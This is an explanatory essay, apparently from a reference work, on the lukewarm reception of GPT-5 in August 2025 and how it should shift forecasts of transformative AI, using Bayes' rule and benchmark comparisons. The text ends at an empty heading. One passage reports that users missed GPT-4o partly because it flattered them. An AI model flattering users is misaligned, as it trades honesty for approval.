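# What the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 says about when transformative AI will arrive

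## The launch of GPT-5 and how a product release can count as evidence

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text of their own. The American company OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It came nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and many observers judged it a modest step. Some AI forecasters then moved their expected dates for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, further into the future. Whether one product launch could justify that change depends partly on facts about the product and partly on elementary probability.

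A person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. Someone might give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2036, and spread the rest over later dates and "never". Lengthening a timeline means shifting probability from earlier dates to later ones. Since "transformative" is hard to define, forecasters usually pick a related milestone instead. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Another is the full automation of AI research and development, when AI can do all the research and engineering work of an AI company. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI is progressing can still give dates years apart if they use different milestones.

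### What OpenAI released

The name GPT-5 covered several models at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch announcement, described a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions and a slower one, GPT-5 Thinking, for harder problems. A *router*, a piece of software inside ChatGPT, decided which of the two received each question. Smaller versions stood behind both. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that came out the same day, paired each new model with the older one it succeeded:

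| OpenAI's label | What it is | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | the fast model | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | a smaller fast model | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | the reasoning model | o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | a smaller reasoning model | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | the smallest reasoning model, for developers | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | the reasoning model with extra computation running in parallel | o3 Pro |

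The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question and whether the answer would need tools. Users could also ask for the reasoning model directly by typing something like "think hard about this". According to OpenAI, the company kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether answers were measured to be correct. After users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each model handled their requests. Paying users could bypass the router by choosing GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. OpenAI planned to combine the system into a single model in the near future.

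Two people could therefore try "GPT-5" in ChatGPT and get different models, depending on how they phrased the question and how much they had already asked that day. The router also malfunctioned on launch day, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Software developers, who reach OpenAI's models through a programming interface (an API), chose a model directly, with no router in between. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) described three sizes, gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, and a setting for how much reasoning the model should do before answering: minimal, low, medium or high. All three were reasoning models. ChatGPT's fast model was a different model from gpt-5 with the reasoning turned down, and developers could use it under a separate name. OpenAI ran the evaluations in its launch announcement at the high setting,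 which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A published score for "GPT-5" and a casual user's impression of "GPT-5" could therefore both be accurate, because they could refer to different models or different amounts of reasoning.

### What the number five had come to promise

Each earlier whole-numbered model in the GPT series had marked a large change. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

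GPT-3 followed in 2020, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with 175 billion parameters. A user could describe a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model could often do it without further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth of the size.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in several ways. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70% to 86%. When human raters compared the two models' answers to about 5,200 prompts from users, they preferred GPT-4's on 70% of them. That is a clear win but a much less dramatic one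 than the bar exam result, which suggests that even a celebrated advance can look smaller in everyday use than on a hard test.

These models owed most of their progress to *pre-training*, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Post-training* is everything that comes afterwards. For GPT-4 this was mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they like. OpenAI found that this stage had little effect on exam performance, with the model doing about equally well on multiple-choice exams with and without it. For several years a better model generally meant a bigger pre-training run, so it was natural to expect GPT-5 to come from the biggest run yet.

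In September 2024 OpenAI opened a second route with o1, the first of its *reasoning models*. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, in an intermediate text that researchers call a chain of thought. It learns to do this in post-training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on a single attempt and o1 solved 74%. The second route builds on the first, because a reasoning model starts out as a pre-trained one, as Fortune (2025) explained.

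OpenAI returned to the first route with GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model to that date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented it as a test of scaled-up pre-training and said that it "doesn't think before it responds". GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the same AIME problems, four times GPT-4o's score, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quoted his warning and judged that pre-training had begun to bring diminishing returns.

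On the day GPT-4.5 was released, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen why the model was not called GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI names a model by the improvement it can predict from roughly ten times more computing power together with better efficiency, as with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and that the new model performed as a 4.5 should. If a half-number step means a factor of ten, a whole-number step would mean something like a hundred. Chen also denied that the returns were shrinking. Fortune wrote that OpenAI appeared to have chosen the name because the model had not shown a step change across the board. Chen had an obvious interest in the more flattering account. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model can perform as well as its training compute predicts and also disappoint people who had hoped for more.

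By then Altman had already announced, on 12 February 2025, that GPT-5 would instead be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including its reasoning model o3. OpenAI later changed the plan slightly and released o3 separately on 16 April, along with the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It released the combined system in August.

The newsletter Understanding AI argued a week after the launch that disappointment had been inevitable because earlier whole-number releases had been so consequential. In its view, everyone had expected GPT-4.5 to be called GPT-5, and o1 deserved the name. OpenAI instead used it to mark a relaunch of ChatGPT as a product. Which model deserved the name is partly a matter of taste. But if OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5" in September 2024 and the August 2025 release "GPT-5.5", the models, their release dates and the true pace of AI progress would have been the same,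 while the public story would probably have been quite different. Anyone whose timeline would have changed under those names was reacting partly to what the models were called.

### From a launch to a forecast

A version number is a poor measure of capability. Forecasters arguing about timelines often use the *time horizon* instead, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. (An agent here is a model with tools and the freedom to take many steps.) METR also reports a stricter version for 80% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

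The figure measures the difficulty of tasks. It doesn't directly measure how long the model can keep running, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do half of everything a professional does in two hours. Among the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The trend matters more for forecasting than any single value. The *doubling time* is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, and a new model is *on trend* if its horizon falls close to an extension of the earlier trend line.

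Whatever the measure, getting from an observation to a changed forecast takes a rule, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. Take two hypotheses. "Near" is the hypothesis that transformative AI will arrive by some date, say the end of 2030, and "far" is the hypothesis that it will not. The observation is that GPT-5 turned out to be a modest step. Bayes' rule gives the probability of "near" after the observation:

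P(near | modest) = P(modest | near) × P(near) ÷ P(modest)

The vertical bar means "given". The same formula holds for "far", and dividing the first by the second cancels the awkward term P(modest), the overall probability of a modest launch. What remains is the rule in its odds form:

new odds of near to far = old odds × [P(modest | near) ÷ P(modest | far)]

The quantity in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 3 on "near", or a probability of 25%, and a modest GPT-5 was half as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is far. The ratio is then one half, so the odds become 1 to 6 and the probability falls to one in seven, or about 14%.

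A forecaster who sees a 25% chance that transformative AI is near can picture 40 equally likely worlds, 10 where it is near and 30 where it is far. Suppose the GPT-5 launch is modest in 40% of the near worlds and 80% of the far ones. Then 4 near worlds and 24 far worlds have a modest launch, so seeing one lowers the forecast to 4 in 28, or about 14%. The other 12 worlds have an impressive launch and split evenly between near and far, so seeing one raises the forecast to 50%. The two possible revisions, each weighted by its probability, must cancel out. Here, a 70% chance of losing about 11 percentage points balances a 30% chance of gaining 25. A forecaster who was almost certain of an impressive launch may therefore move only a little if it comes and a long way if it does not. But someone whose forecast would not have risen at all after an impressive launch cannot consistently lower it after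 a modest one.

Under this rule, the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how surprising the event is. If the 40% and 80% were 4% and 8%, a modest GPT-5 would have astonished everyone, but the ratio would still be one half and the forecast would still fall to 14%. If they were 75% and 80%, the forecast would fall only from 25% to about 24%. Evidence is *diagnostic* when its likelihood ratio is far enough from 1 that it should move beliefs noticeably, so even a bitterly disappointing event may not be diagnostic.

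A forecaster has to estimate the two probabilities for GPT-5. This means imagining August 2025 in a world where transformative AI is near and in one where it is far, with OpenAI building, naming and selling its models under the pressures it actually faced, and estimating how often a launch like this one would occur in each. The forecaster can then judge whether a modest GPT-5 would have been much less likely in the first world than in the second.

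## What people were disappointed by

"GPT-5 was a modest step" is too vague an observation to update on using Bayes' rule. Between the launch on 7 August and early September 2025, people complained about a bar chart, broken software, the loss of a chatbot they had grown fond of, badly labelled maps and the new model's mathematics. Some of these complaints are much more relevant to the pace of AI progress than others.

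### The build-up and the livestream

Altman had been raising expectations for months. In January he wrote that he was "now confident we know how to build AGI", which IEEE Spectrum (2025) recalled after the launch. Shortly before the livestream he posted an image of the Death Star from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*. In his 9 August essay *GPT-5*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the rebels later destroy the Death Star, and wrote that the post had almost six million views.

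On the livestream, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". People don't expect someone with a doctorate to misspell the names of American states, so basic mistakes like this counted against his claim, even if earlier models had made them too.

The presentation also had mistakes. On one chart of coding scores, the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as the bar for o3's 69.1%, and the bars for o3 and GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%, were the same height, according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who liked the model, complained of mislabelled plots and buggy demonstrations.

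Opinion turned within hours. Marcus reported that on the betting site Polymarket, the odds of OpenAI having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. One trader made $10,000 by backing Google's Gemini in what Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, called a popularity contest. The bet was about which company would be ahead three weeks later, and a Google lead would not be a sign that AI in general had slowed down.

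### The router, GPT-4o and the viral mistakes

On 8 August, Altman wrote that the router had failed "for a chunk of the day" at launch, and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Even a working router can misjudge a question. Ethan Mollick, a professor who had early access, found that it classed one of his test requests as easy about two-thirds of the time. On 9 August he wrote that people asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, occasionally within a single conversation. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Mollick was referring to a ranking that placed GPT-5 first when it reasoned at length but below the older GPT-4.1 when it reasoned minimally.

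The blogger thezvi collected dozens of early reactions to GPT-5 in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, though it was often unclear which model people had used. Many who had tried both thought the reasoning model was good but the fast one was little better than GPT-4o, or worse.

Users complained most loudly about the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT without warning when it introduced GPT-5. This disrupted some users' working routines, and others said they had lost a companion. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit post that accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes, and its writer credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. About 3,000 people signed a petition. Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it within days. He later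 called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. At a dinner with reporters the following week, he admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

People missed GPT-4o partly because it flattered them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that he would expect an outcry like this if OpenAI had made general progress against flattery and manipulation. If it had, some users were angry about an improvement. But others said they had no use for the praise and preferred GPT-4o for creative work.

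Screenshots of GPT-5's mistakes spread on social media. *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, a press article, listed some of the invented states on a GPT-5 map of the US, including "Krizona" and "New Jefst". Other users caught the model miscounting the letters in a word. Some defenders replied that GPT-5 still relied on an older model to draw pictures. Marcus thought this a poor excuse for a system that OpenAI had sold as "fully multimodal". That is a fair criticism of the marketing, but if the defenders were right, the maps are weak evidence about the new language model.

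Viral mistakes are also a very biased sample of a model's answers. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. If each asked one question a week and one answer in a million was absurd, there would be 700 absurd answers every week, and people would share the funniest. A model with a tenth of that error rate would still produce 70 a week, which is plenty to share. thezvi observed that the person who posted one widely viewed set of failures had gone looking for the questions that make these models look most stupid.

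### The argument about a plateau

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had criticised OpenAI's approach for years. He called the launch "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and might be a moderate improvement, but objected that, like its predecessors, it lost track of the rules of chess, misunderstood images and made up facts.

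Marcus traced these failures to a weakness he had first described in 1998. He argued that neural networks do well on material that resembles their training data but generalise poorly beyond it. That same week, researchers at Arizona State University published a study concluding that the step-by-step reasoning of language models breaks down in the same way, and Marcus took it as vindication. If the weakness is inherent in the method, making the models larger will not fix it, and AGI will require something else. Marcus favoured combining neural networks with explicit symbolic models of the world.

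This argument depends fairly little on GPT-5. The Arizona study would be just as strong or weak if OpenAI had released nothing that week. Recurring mistakes fit both Marcus's theory and the view that each generation of models makes fewer of them, and Marcus himself mentioned a letter-counting error that OpenAI had already corrected.

In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (The New Yorker, 12 August 2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport made a more historical case. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve predictably as they grow, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. But in 2024 a larger model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The companies turned to post-training, which Newport compared to souping up a car they had already built. He thought this produced narrower gains, such as better programming,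 without the broad new abilities that came from scale. He expected steady, gradual advances and thought talk of superintelligence might come to seem unserious.

The turning point in Newport's story is Orion, whose disappointing results the press had reported in November 2024. Forecasters who adjusted for that news and for GPT-4.5's reception in February 2025 had already accounted for much of his argument before GPT-5 appeared.

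Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, suggested in The Conversation (2025) on 11 August that GPT-5 might mark a shift away from ever more complicated models. A week later, a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) asked whether an "AI winter" had arrived. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), in the Financial Times, quoted several researchers on the question. Stuart Russell of Berkeley compared the moment to the 1980s, when investors abandoned AI because it wasn't making money. Yann LeCun of Meta saw diminishing returns in models trained purely on text but no ceiling for systems that also learn from video. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face said people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it. These are three separate claims, and only LeCun's is directly about how fast the technology can improve.

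The same article quoted Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications rather than "abstract ideas like AGI". The article initially left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. After he objected, the newspaper added the sentence without noting the change in a correction, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

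These articles are not independent observations. The New Yorker, IEEE Spectrum and Fortune (*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman, 2025) all repeated some version of Marcus's slogan, and the Financial Times interviewed him. On 3 September he made his case himself in the New York Times (*The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus, 2025). The evidence was even thinner further from the source. *GPT-5* (thezvi) quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, as saying that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

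Favourable reviewers described a step of about the same size. Lambert called what OpenAI had delivered "phenomenal", mainly because such a capable system was cheap enough for everyone, but he considered it a solid step along the existing trend and "nothing like a step change". Understanding AI's reviewer found GPT-5 the most capable model he had used but not a dramatic breakthrough. *The march of AI*, a press article on the launch, said the model was the best in the world in several areas, but "only by a slim margin", and added that a few more years of such progress could produce systems of transformative power. Newport and the article largely agreed about what GPT-5 was but disagreed about where a series of such steps would lead, which the launch could not settle.

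### Which complaints could bear on timelines

Most of the complaints about GPT-5 are very weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because people would be about as likely to make them whether it was coming soon or much later.

| Kind of complaint | Examples | Would it differ between near and far worlds? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The "PhD-level" claim, the faulty charts, the buggy demonstrations | Hardly. A company can oversell a model or mislabel a chart in either world. |
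| Product decisions | The sudden removal of GPT-4o, the cooler tone, the usage limits | Hardly. These were choices about how to run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. |
| Routing faults | The failure on 7 August, hard questions going to the fast model | Very little. The reasoning model was just as capable while the router was broken. |
| Ability of the best GPT-5 model | Little or no gain over o3 in some experts' tests | Yes. Large gains should be more common where progress is fast. |

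The viral mistakes are hard to assign to a single row because screenshots rarely show which model produced the answer. Mistakes by the reasoning model belong in the last row, and mistakes the fast model made after a bad routing decision belong in the third.

People did draw conclusions about AGI from the other rows. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a user who had believed that AGI was just around the corner lists the loss of features such as the choice of model among the reasons for losing that faith. The annoyance was reasonable, but OpenAI could remove a menu and restore it the following week whether or not AGI was close.

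Even if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, a company on course to build it would still have had five years to go when GPT-5 launched, and would still have been relying mostly on people to prepare its launches. The clumsiness of the launch is therefore not much evidence against that date. It would be some evidence if the cut-off were the end of 2025, because a company that close would probably let its models check its charts and test its router.

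### Disappointment as a gap

People may be more disappointed because the result was worse or because they expected more, and their disappointment alone doesn't show which. Even Marcus thought that without Altman's hints "people might have been fine with just another incremental update". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) made the same point about the industry's promises in general.

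Made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose GPT-5 could have turned out to be a leap, a solid step or a weak one, with these probabilities:

| | Leap | Solid step | Weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is near | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Transformative AI is far | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If an audience expects a solid step, only a weak one will disappoint them. A weak step happens in 10% of near worlds and 30% of far ones, a likelihood ratio of one third, so hearing that people are disappointed should lower a 25% forecast to 10%. If months of hype have led the audience to expect a leap, a solid step will disappoint them too. Disappointment then occurs in 70% of near worlds and 90% of far ones, so the ratio rises to seven ninths and the forecast falls only to about 21%. The hype has made disappointment more common and less informative. A forecaster who ignores the audience and sees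 for herself that the model is a solid step learns nothing about timelines in this example, because solid steps are equally common in both worlds.

The calculation assumes that the company hypes its models equally in either case. If OpenAI promised great things only when it had them, its promises would be evidence, but it has reason to make them anyway because it needs to sell subscriptions and raise money. Either way, public mood is a poor substitute for examining the model directly.

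### What experienced testers found

The best argument that the reception was informative rests on a few people who examined the model directly. In his piece *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford relied on testers with a good record of judging models in their own fields, and he summed up their verdict as "meh". He set aside ordinary users, whom he compared to drinkers who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one, and enthusiasts who praise every model they receive early.

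The mathematician Daniel Litt was among those disappointed. He keeps a set of questions just beyond what o3 and its rivals could solve, so even a small improvement should let a new model solve some of them. Litt tried GPT-5 Thinking and Pro, so neither the router nor the loss of GPT-4o could have affected the result, and he compared them with o3 rather than with anything Altman had promised. He found at most a very slight improvement. On one problem, the model found a paper that would have let a human expert solve it easily, but ignored it and cited a paper that didn't exist.

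Litt's conclusions were tentative, because he had spent only a couple of hours with the models and thought he had underrated o3 at a similar stage. He also thought web search was much improved, since GPT-5 had found a reference he had been trying to track down for a couple of days.

Wildeford's other example is Jesse Richardson, a leading election forecaster who did not find GPT-5 good at forecasting elections. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 could be much better at this than earlier models and still not be good at it.

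Programmers tended to be more impressed than mathematicians. One developer, Taelin, reported that GPT-5 Thinking had solved several very hard debugging problems that every earlier model had failed to solve. The technologist Nabeel Qureshi found GPT-5 Thinking sometimes better than o3 and sometimes worse, but thought GPT-5 Pro was clearly the smartest model available for complex questions. After several days of use, thezvi thought both were substantial upgrades on their predecessors, chiefly because they made things up less often. Experts' opinions therefore depended partly on their field, and a forecaster who heard only from mathematicians would have been too pessimistic.

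Still, little visible progress in research mathematics is somewhat more likely if transformative AI is far away. It counts most against the fastest scenarios. OpenAI's first demonstration of o3, in December 2024, had led some people to think that reinforcement learning might bring extremely rapid gains during 2025. Wildeford argued that if this were true, GPT-5 should have leapt ahead, and that its failure to do so "weighs strongly against that hypothesis". Lambert, though enthusiastic, also thought the release strained the arguments for an exponential takeoff. Both still considered GPT-5 on trend. A forecaster who had put much of her probability on 2026 or 2027 therefore had more reason to reconsider than one who had put it on 2030.

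## Choosing what to compare GPT-5 with

Litt, who found at most a slight improvement, was comparing GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and returned in August 2025 would have compared it with GPT-4, and found that it could now search the web, run its own code and solve competition problems that GPT-4 almost never got right. A programmer choosing a subscription that month mostly wanted to know whether GPT-5 was better than Claude. All three could reach different conclusions about GPT-5 without any of them being wrong.

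### Against GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, almost 29 months before GPT-5. A New Scientist article claimed that on many tests the improvement since then was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked the article's writer, Alex Wilkins, which tests he meant, he named MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

GPT-4 had gained 42 percentage points on MMLU, which left only 14 for all later models to gain. Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show much progress. The comparison also depends on whether we count passes or failures. GPT-4 failed a third of the HumanEval exercises and GPT-5 failed about one in fifteen. GPT-5 therefore cut the failure rate five-fold, while GPT-4 had cut GPT-3's rate only three-fold.

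Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dealt with saturation by using different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) for each generation. It looked for benchmarks that the field had often cited in the years before each release and that the older model struggled with. For GPT-5 these included GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions, and practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition. Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both generations. The table combines Wilkins's two tests with scores from Epoch AI's current listings.

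| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 36% | 86% |
| Practice AIME papers | – | 1% | 91% |

Epoch AI could not get the original GPT-4's scores on some newer tests, so it used scores from later versions of GPT-4, including a substantially improved April 2024 version for the AIME math exams. If anything, this made GPT-5's gain over the original GPT-4 look smaller than it was.

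Choosing tests this way biases the comparison in the opposite direction from Wilkins's choice. A test that the old model fails leaves plenty of room for improvement, and if the test is widely discussed, companies will want to do well on it. Wildeford pointed out that benchmarks favour well-specified tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning helps most. A jump from 1% to 91% on competition mathematics doesn't mean GPT-5 improved as much at legal advice. Epoch AI acknowledged that its comparison was subjective.

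On a third kind of test, GPT-4 would have seemed more disappointing than GPT-5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning rather than memory. According to its co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024), scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-5 scored 65.7%.

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it avoids saturation. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete said very similar figures suggested a relative slowdown, though it noted that GPT-5 had taken five months less to arrive. Allowing for those months removes the slowdown. A 36-fold increase over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 5.2 doublings, or one every six and a half months. A 25-fold increase over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The estimates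 are too rough for that difference to matter, but they don't suggest that progress was slower from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Against o3 and the rivals of August 2025

GPT-5's main competitors were Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI on 9 July; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5; and the June version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two more relevant tests are SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a described problem in a body of real code, and FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems.

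| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 69.1% | – | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| FrontierMath | 26.3% | 15.8% | – | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | 61% | 66.7% | 36% (Opus 4) | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | 7% | 16% | 9% (Opus 4) | 5% |

The first three rows use the companies' own figures, except for Grok 4's GPQA score, which comes from Epoch AI. OpenAI reported the scores for GPT-5 and o3, Google DeepMind reported Gemini's, and Anthropic's are taken from Willison's copy of its results. For the two ARC-AGI rows, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* page lists the rest. All of these scores are now out of date. Epoch AI lists a best score of 96% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1,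 and ranks GPT-5 71st among the models it tracks.

GPT-5 was roughly level with the best rival on most of these tests, but clearly behind Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4 cost between $2 and $4 per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with $0.73 for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. GPT-5 may have been ahead in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI has since revised FrontierMath, and on the hardest tier of the new version GPT-5 scores 22% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0%.

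The smallest gaps in the table don't show which model is better. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they did not run reliably on its computers. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 71%, if it had failed all 23, to about 76%, if it had solved them all. Claude's 74.5% falls inside that range. OpenAI also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and prompted it to check its solutions, while Anthropic ran Claude on this test without extended thinking. Wildeford reported that GPT-5 scored below Claude in Epoch AI's own test at the time.

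OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 and o3 are easier to compare, but the improvement varies widely between tests. GPT-5 solved two-thirds more FrontierMath problems than o3 but scored only about two points higher on GPQA. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, GPT-5 scored 97% on telecom problems, up from o3's 58%, and 63% on airline problems, down from o3's 65%.

Even one of OpenAI's favourite results depends on which older model GPT-5 is compared with. The company advertised that GPT-5 made up far fewer facts than o3. On one test, LongFact-Concepts, the share of false claims fell from 5.2% with o3 to 1.0% with GPT-5. But GPT-4.1, an older model without o3's long reasoning, had a rate of only 0.7%, so on this test GPT-5 had mostly fixed a problem introduced with o3. On another test, FActScore, GPT-5 was better than both, with 2.8% against 6.7% for GPT-4.1 and 23.5% for o3.

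On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 was a step backwards from the preview of o3 that OpenAI publicly demonstrated in December 2024. The preview scored 75.7%, ten points more than GPT-5 did eight months later, but it used far more computation per puzzle, and OpenAI never released it in that form. The version of o3 that OpenAI did release scored 53% with medium reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), so GPT-5 was well ahead of the o3 that people could use.

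### Why frequent releases make each step look small

Suppose some measure of ability doubles every seven months. After *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/7, which is about 18 over 29 months and less than 1.5 over four months. At the same rate of progress, someone who compares only the start and end of the 29 months sees an 18-fold leap, while someone who tries a new model every four months sees a little over seven modest steps that multiply to the same 18.

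Something like this did happen between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index fits a statistical model to the results of 59 benchmarks, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

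Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* page lists a score of 122 on the index, and its *o3* page lists 147. GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI had already made 25 of the 28 points of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when it released o3, so anyone who had kept up with the releases saw a gain of only three points. The yearly rates are similar, though, at about 12 points a year over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 10 a year over the nearly four months from o3 to GPT-5.

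The second rate is much less reliable. Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval for o3's score at roughly 145.3 to 148.5, which is as wide as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. It also finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, GPT-5 should have beaten o3 by a little over four points. The actual gain was slightly smaller, but the shortfall is too small to distinguish a slowdown from noise.

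Comparing models over a longer fixed interval is usually more informative. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o on 6 August 2024, almost exactly a year before GPT-5, and it scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 scored 86%, which is a large gain for one year, but a user who had moved from GPT-4o to o1 to o3 to GPT-5 would have seen it in smaller steps.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that more frequent releases explained the disappointment better than a slowdown did. Interconnects had similarly written at launch that progress had felt slower for a while because each step was smaller. But frequent releases do not prove that progress is steady, since the steps would also look small if companies released models often while improving them more and more slowly. Distinguishing the two cases requires calculating the rate of improvement.

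### What the name invited

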